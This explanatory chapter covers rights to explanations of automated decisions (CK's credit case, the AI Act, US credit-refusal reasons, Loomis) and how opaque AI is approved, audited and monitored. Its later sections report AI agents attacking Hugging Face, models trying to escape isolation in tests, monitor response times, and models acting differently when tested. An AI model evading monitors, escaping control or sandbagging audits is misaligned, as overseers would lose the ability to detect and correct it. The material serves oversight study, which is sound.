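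The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman in Austria, whom the judges call CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain to CK the logic of the assessment. The agency refused to add to what it had already told her, citing trade secrets. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law. It had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, but she could not work out from this how it had reached the score. The ruling was final, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce it, saying the agency had already done enough.

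CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert. He thought the agency should disclose the data it had used about her (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He thought it should also list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the disclosure.

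There were strong signs that the agency's account was false. The agency told CK that her credit standing was very good, but the phone company had refused her because of a bad assessment. An account based on equal weighting, however plausible it may have sounded, could hardly have accurately described a calculation that gave the opposite result.

### The procedure "actually applied"

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of how the automated system works and of its result. Without an explanation, CK could not properly use her right to contest the decision. The company must give her a concise, easily understood explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to tell which of her personal data the company used and how.

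Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court also held that a company still has a duty to explain when the calculation is complex. For a credit profile, it suggested that the Austrian court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result.

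The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made. A company can meet part of this requirement with any model, because people chose the data, the outcome to predict and the score needed for approval, and can describe those choices accurately. It is harder to explain faithfully how the model weighs the data. If the model is a large neural network, a short explanation will be an approximation, and the Court did not say how accurate it must be.

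A counterfactual is easier to get right, because the company can run the model on the changed data and confirm the result. It may still be of little practical use. If CK learns that she would have passed had she been ten years older, she can't change her age, although she could contest its use. Even if the company gives her a counterfactual, as the Court suggested, it must still tell her which data it used. A separate part of Article 15 lets her see those data, and she can have any errors corrected.

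If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much an applicant such as CK may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret. The Court held that a country cannot decide this in advance, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

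This arrangement could allow the agency's claims to be checked, because an expert working for a court could test them in confidence against other people's scores, which CK could not do alone. However, the Court of Justice of the European Union only interprets EU law, and its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes that the national court still has to decide the dispute. By the time of the judgment, more than five years had passed since the final Austrian ruling in CK's favour, which is longer than most people would pursue a €10 phone contract.

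In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having made any decision, and the phone company could say it didn't know how the score worked. But Article 22 doesn't apply when a person considers the score along with other evidence and makes a real decision.

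### When a person makes the final decision

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, published by the European Commission, gives a person the right to an explanation from the organisation that used the AI system if several conditions hold:

- The organisation based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems for hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Article 86 excludes those for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply.
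- The decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree.
- The person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No exception in EU or national law applies, and no other EU law already gives her the same right.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes from the last condition that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. Article 86 still matters for many decisions, such as when a recruiter reads a model's ranking and then chooses whom to interview.

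Article 86 requires the organisation to explain "the role of the AI system" in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A recruiter might tell an applicant that the software ranked her 140th of 200 and that the recruiter read only the top 50 applications. The recruiter needs no explanation tool to write this, and the account could be entirely faithful. The applicant would learn that no human had considered her, which is a good ground for complaint. But she would not learn why the software ranked her 140th, and the article does not clearly entitle her to know.

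If the recruiter did read the application, the system's role is harder to describe, because she may not know how much the ranking influenced her. In the university admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, researchers could measure a score's influence only by showing officers different scores at random and comparing thousands of decisions. They could not have learned from an explanation of the model how much weight an officer gave its score in one case.

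French law demands more of public bodies. Under the Digital Republic Act of 2016, someone affected by a decision based on an algorithm can ask how far the algorithm contributed, what data it used, where the data came from, and what weights it applied to their situation. This applies even if an official made the final decision. Officials who use a short points system can easily meet the requirement, but a neural network has no single weight for income that they could report. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that officials must be able to explain in detail how an algorithm works if they let it decide alone. It also barred them from relying solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the officials' control.

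### Has the AI Act's right started to apply?

In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to the legal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus does not change or postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

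It therefore keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the remaining provisions apply from that day unless the Omnibus postponed them. Two other law firms' briefings support this reading in general terms. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) says that the postponement for high-risk systems covers only Chapter III, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) says that obligations the amendments don't address keep their dates.

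The right may nevertheless have little force yet. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule in Section 1 of Chapter III that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

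The bank can also argue that the Act does not cover its model. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems introduced before the date on which Chapter III applies only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. If the date is 2 December 2027, every credit model in use today is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether a lender changes its model's "design" by refitting it on new data every month.

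The bank's arguments seem stronger for existing systems, but a court may have to settle the matter. Meanwhile, someone refused by an automated decision has a firmer claim under the GDPR. That law may change too, since White & Case reports that amendments to it were still being negotiated when the Omnibus took effect.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American law has required reasons for credit refusals since the 1970s, long before lenders used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This requirement applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low.

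The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

Suppose an American lender uses the three-feature loan formula from earlier,

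score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt + 3 × years in job

with money now in thousands of dollars and the same pass mark of 20. The applicant with an income of 40, debts of 10 and two years in her job again scores 18.

To choose the principal reasons, the commentary allows the lender to compare her points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors on which she falls furthest behind are the reasons for the refusal. With invented averages, the comparison might look like this:

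| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her difference from them | Average of all applicants | Her difference from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | −2 | 27 | −7 |
| Debt | −8 | −11 | +3 | −6 | −2 |
| Years in job | 6 | 10 | −4 | 9 | −3 |
| Total | 18 | 21 | −3 | 30 | −12 |

If the lender compares her with those who just passed, it might send this notice:

> We are unable to approve your loan. The principal reasons for our decision are:
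>
> 1. Length of employment
> 2. Income

The notice is true, because both factors lowered her score relative to people who were approved. It is also useful. If the lender recorded two years in her job but she has been there for three, she can correct the mistake and raise her score to 21. If the record is right, she knows two things that would help her next application.

The notice is incomplete, though, because it doesn't mention debt. Paying off $2,500 would bring her to exactly 20, and she may find that easier than earning $4,000 more a year or waiting another eight months. Debt is missing because she owes less than the typical person who narrowly passed. If the lender had compared her with all applicants, the notice would have listed income first, then length of employment, then debt. Both lists accurately reflect the same formula, and the lender can choose which one to give her.

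The lender could fix this omission by adding the counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested, telling her that it would have approved her with debts of $7,500. She still could not tell whether that would be true after the lender next refits its model, or whether the lender refuses one racial group more often than another.

### Can a lender give reasons for an opaque model?

The commentary's methods work well for a formula in which each factor adds its own points to the score. A neural network doesn't provide separate points for each factor, so lenders can instead use SHAP to divide the score among the features. For the formula above, SHAP would give exactly the differences in the table, with either group's averages as the reference. SHAP also produces a ranked list for a network, but a feature's high rank doesn't show that changing it would help the applicant.

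The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, addressed this problem in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. The Bureau noted that some lenders rely on post-hoc explanations, which only approximate the model. It warned that these lenders must be able to check the accuracy of the approximations, which may be impossible with some models.

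The second circular, in 2023, dealt with lenders that pick the closest match from the Bureau's sample list of reasons. If a lender's model rejects an applicant because of her profession, for example, the lender probably can't give "insufficient projected income" as the reason. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, it should tell her more than "purchasing history".

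Circulars are guidance, and the Bureau can withdraw them without changing the regulation. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. Applicants can therefore rely more safely on Regulation B itself, which requires lenders to give specific principal reasons whatever kind of model they use.

A lender can test whether its list of reasons is faithful by replacing the applicant's values for the listed factors with those of someone who just passed, then running the model again. In the example, changing her points for employment and income raises her score from 18 to 24, so the stated reasons were enough to account for the refusal. If a neural network's score hardly moved after such a change, the lender should not send the notice. A successful test would not prove that the list was complete, and the applicant can't run the test herself. She can supply missing facts, correct her record,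 apply elsewhere or complain, but to challenge the accuracy of the reasons she needs a regulator or a court to obtain evidence from the lender.

### A secret score at sentencing

A criminal defendant may have less information about a model than someone refused a loan. In 2013 the police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

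Loomis argued that he could not check whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept its method secret. He also objected that the score described groups of similar offenders and not him, and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could see the scores and check the information behind them, which came from his answers and his criminal record. The trial judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

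The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must include a warning to judges that the method is secret, that the score is based on group data, that nobody had yet checked it against Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about the score's treatment of minorities.

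These warnings are accurate, but they don't explain Loomis's own score. A judge who reads that a score may be unreliable can't tell whether it is too high or too low for the defendant in front of her. Loomis could point out a wrong entry in his criminal record, but he couldn't argue that the formula gave too much weight to his age, because he didn't know the weight.

Technical limits were not the main obstacle. If Rudin is right that experts designed COMPAS by hand, Northpointe could have explained it faithfully by disclosing the formula. Even if the formula was a legitimate trade secret, the judges could have examined it in confidence, as the Court of Justice later required in cases like CK's. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the Wisconsin court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The lawyers on both sides could answer few of the judges'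 questions about how it worked, and the majority had denied Northpointe's request to submit a brief.

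## How can a system be approved for use when no one can fully explain it?

The Wisconsin judges let courts keep using a score whose workings neither they nor the lawyers understood. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and cars face a similar decision, often before a system has harmed anyone. With conventional software, they can ask engineers which part of the design meets each safety requirement and which test confirms it. Engineers can't trace requirements this way in a learned model, so regulators and developers try to compensate with other safeguards.

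### Where the trail stops

In conventional safety engineering, engineers write down each requirement, record which part of the program carries it out, and attach a test. Reviewers can use these records to find requirements that no code carries out, and code that may do something nobody asked for because it matches no requirement. Engineers who follow DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, must keep such records and, for the most critical software, test every decision in the code.

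One requirement might be that a car travelling at 15 metres a second must brake for a stationary object within its stopping distance of 26.25 metres. A few lines of code compare the distance to the object with the stopping distance, and a tester can place an object 26 metres away to see whether the car brakes. If it doesn't, the engineers know which lines to check.

A reviewer can trace the requirement that the car must detect pedestrians only as far as a file of perhaps ten million parameters. Nobody can point to the parameters that deal with pedestrians in raincoats. A reviewer also can't work backwards from the parameters to find behaviour that nobody asked for, such as the low risk that the pneumonia models gave asthma patients. Testing every line of code doesn't help, because almost all of a network's code runs for every photograph. If engineers retrain the network to correct one mistake,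 all the parameters may change, so they have to repeat their earlier tests.

*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar difficulty in tracing problems from the training data to the finished system. Engineers have reasonable tools for working out how errors in a distance sensor affect a vehicle's planned movements. But if the people who labelled a set of traffic images often disagreed, nobody can work out how that affects a car trained on those images.

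### Limits, monitors and staged release

A company that doesn't know how its car behaves in snow can keep it off the road when it snows. Such operating limits avoid the need to know how a model handles unfamiliar conditions, but they don't protect against faults in permitted conditions, such as the Waymo cars' failure to stop for school buses. They also depend on someone recognising when the system has reached the limit. Snow is easy to detect, but a patient unlike any in the training data may look ordinary. Chatbots are even harder to limit, because users can type anything. Shen and colleagues treat it as an unsolved research problem to certify which uses a system is suitable for.

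A simple, independent monitor can stop a system even if no one knows why it made a mistake. In a car, the monitor could be a short, hand-written program that brakes whenever the radar detects a solid object within the stopping distance. If the main network misses one obstacle in 1,000, the monitor misses one in 10,000, and the misses are independent, both will miss only one in ten million. The misses won't be independent if the network and the monitor use the same faulty sensor. A simple monitor also can't stop harm that no simple rule can recognise, such as a wrong diagnosis or an unfair loan refusal. The National Academies note that researchers have put mathematical guardrails of this kind around learned controllers, but that most robotics problems are too complex for them.

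The monitors for language models are usually learned models themselves. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI checks the internal activity of its most capable models at every token when they use tools, and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff have another 30 minutes either to show that it is false or to pause the activity. An agent could therefore act for an hour before anyone stopped it. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors.

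When no one knows how often a system will fail in real use, a company can find out through staged release, which means releasing it to a few people before everyone else. Suppose a chatbot makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 conversations. If its first users have 1,000 conversations a day, there is about a 50% chance that the mistake will appear within a week, and few people will be harmed. If the company instead releases the chatbot to everyone at once, and people have ten million conversations with it a day, the mistake will occur about 1,000 times on the first day.

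A small release can still miss rarer mistakes, slow harm, and problems that arise only when many copies interact, as OpenAI's agents did. It also offers little protection if the first failure could be a disaster. According to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, argues that releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge is no longer enough for increasingly powerful AI. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error.

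### Learning from use

Monitoring a system after release can show whether conditions have changed since the tests. Shen and colleagues consider such monitoring relatively easy once someone has chosen what to measure, but every method for spotting abnormal results needs a description of what counts as abnormal. Measuring more things also produces more false alarms, as does testing many small groups for bias.

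Incident reports let regulators and other companies learn from failures that one company might keep to itself. Since 2021, American regulators have required self-driving companies to report all crashes, and they have received more than 3,000 reports, according to the National Academies. Calculating a crash rate also requires knowing how far the cars drove. Reports cover only failures that people noticed, so they leave out most wrongly refused loans.

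Outside audits can tell the public what a developer knows about a system, as Rotterdam's audit did for the welfare-fraud model. But auditors can't report a fault that appears neither in the records nor in their own tests.

Liability gives companies a reason to find faults that regulators don't know about, and some laws let victims claim compensation without having to explain the software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the injured person shows that a defect is likely, a court can presume it existed. In Britain, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

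Liability can't compensate people for harm that nobody traces to the system, or for damage greater than the company can pay. It also usually comes late. For example, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

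### A safety case for a queue of X-rays

A safety case brings such safeguards together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

Suppose a hospital wants to use an opaque network that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspected cases up the radiologists' queue. A radiologist still reads every scan, taking at most three minutes on each. The hospital claims the network will find at least nine in ten untreated collapsed lungs and never delay anyone by more than 36 minutes.

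| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network delays nobody by more than 36 minutes | At most 12 scans can overtake any other scan | Tests and proof of the written queue program, and records of reading times |
| The network flags at least 90% of untreated collapsed lungs | It flagged more than 90% of collapsed lungs in a test | 184 of 200 cases in the hospital's past scans |
| Both remain true | Staff will notice a change | Monthly comparison with the radiologists' findings |

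The first claim holds however the network makes its decisions, because the written queue program sets the limit. The second may not hold for untreated patients. Doctors treat many collapsed lungs with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. If the network has learned to recognise drains, it will do well on patients already treated and badly on those who most need treatment. In the hospital's test, it might have flagged 156 of 160 patients with drains but only 28 of 40 without. That would be 92% of all the patients but only 70% of the untreated ones.

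In 2020, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues reported this problem in a real model, whose AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.94 among patients with drains and 0.77 among those without. A hospital that knows about drains can test the two groups separately. But without a faithful explanation of the network, it can't rule out another shortcut nobody has thought of. Monthly checks might take a long time to reveal one. If the hospital sees five untreated cases a month, a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 70% means only one extra miss in that time.

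The hospital could still reasonably approve the network for ordering the queue, if its doctors consider a delay of 36 minutes acceptable. It would have much weaker grounds for leaving unflagged scans unread. Even using the network only to order the queue assumes that radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as before. The hospital would have to test this separately, because people may read less carefully when a machine has found nothing.

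### Aircraft, medical devices and cars

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance, which moves much of the tracing from code to data. Suppose a camera system must recognise runways in light rain. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, the developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training images cover them, keeps separate images for testing, and estimates how much worse the model might do on new data. EASA also asks for explanations that pilots and other users can act on, but not for an account of every parameter.

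Learning assurance connects requirements to data and data to tests, but it doesn't explain the model in between. This matters particularly in aviation, where regulators expect a system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. EASA has therefore been cautious, and its 2024 guidance covers only systems that assist people or work with them, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025, the agency published its first proposal for detailed specifications.

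The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices by January 2025. Manufacturers usually need new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety, which complicates updates to models that improve with retraining. Under guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make changes that follow it without a new application.

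For the X-ray network, such a plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, as long as the new version finds at least 90% of untreated collapsed lungs. The plan replaces a review of each new model with a test agreed in advance, so it can't catch problems the test doesn't cover. Because of model multiplicity, the new version might also find as many cases as the old one but miss different patients. A careful plan would limit how many results could change and require doctors to review those that did.

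For cars, the rules rely more on operating limits and results. UN Regulation No. 157, which countries adopted in 2020, initially allowed automated lane-keeping only at speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Countries later raised the limit to 130. Authorities test the vehicles and audit how the manufacturer manages safety. UN negotiators have since worked on broader rules that would require manufacturers to present a safety case and monitor their vehicles in use.

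Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and commits an offence if it withholds or misstates safety information. Government inspectors can investigate incidents without having to assign blame. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

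The British standard requires the least knowledge of how a model works but is the hardest to check before release, because comparing death rates takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

### Laws for the most capable models

A general language model has no single use for which a regulator could set limits or agree a test, so American states have concentrated on the developer. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits. The main duties in the law, Senate Bill 315, apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire outsiders to check that they comply. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* explains that a risk is catastrophic if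 a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The audits begin in January 2028. From January 2027, companies must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Fines can reach $3 million per violation, which is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company required to hire auditors.

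Each company writes its own framework, so an audit of compliance may show little about safety. A company that promised one week of testing would comply by testing for a week, whether or not that was long enough. Before the law passed, the industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, but this doesn't settle what they should measure. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but the largest companies would then be setting standards for themselves.

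From January 2029, California's Assembly Bill 1405 will require anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register first. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that auditors can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. But the law doesn't require any company to have an audit. Nine days after signing the law, Governor Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and to consider placing approved auditors inside the leading AI companies.

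At the federal level, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, sets no common testing method. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date.

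### OpenAI's safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models could use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge at each level and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

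The guidelines give people inside the company several ways to stop a run. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the team has to answer. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the senior leaders who then review the case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. This could have helped OpenAI act on the warning signs it had in May.

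The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines cover only training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and from there to public release. The company also considers it responsible to train its most capable models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. These attempts can reveal weaknesses in the barriers, but they don't explain why a model would try to get past them.

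On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will have six people at the company for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes these projects but argues that they fall well short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

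### Do audits certify only what was tested?

Critics of audits can argue that an audit that finds no dangerous behaviour shows only how one version of a model behaved in particular tests. A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested or receives a phrase that no tester tried. Models also change quickly. OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra, so a developer could release and replace several versions between yearly audits.

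This is a good reason not to treat a successful audit as proof of safety, but auditors can examine more than a model's answers. Apollo plans to assess four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training did not reward them for subverting their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

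Evidence for the first comes from training records and for the third from real use, so a model that behaves well only in tests would not necessarily pass. But the third depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose employees have used a model for n tasks and the monitors have found no attempts. If the monitors catch a share c of all attempts, the 3/n rule becomes

highest plausible rate of attempts = 3 / (n × c)

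If monitors that catch every attempt find none in 100,000 tasks, the upper limit on the rate is three attempts per 100,000 tasks. If the monitors catch only a tenth of attempts, the limit is 30 per 100,000. If nobody knows what fraction they catch, the clean record sets no limit.

Auditors can estimate c by instructing a model to misbehave and counting how often the monitors detect it. However, a model that misbehaves without instructions may leave different signs, so this estimate may be wrong. Better methods for reading a model's internal activity could reduce this uncertainty.

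Until then, an auditor can approve a particular version of a model for stated uses and list what it could not examine. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows some of this. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. A regulator could also require a new assessment whenever a developer retrains the model or gives it new tools, instead of waiting for the next yearly audit.
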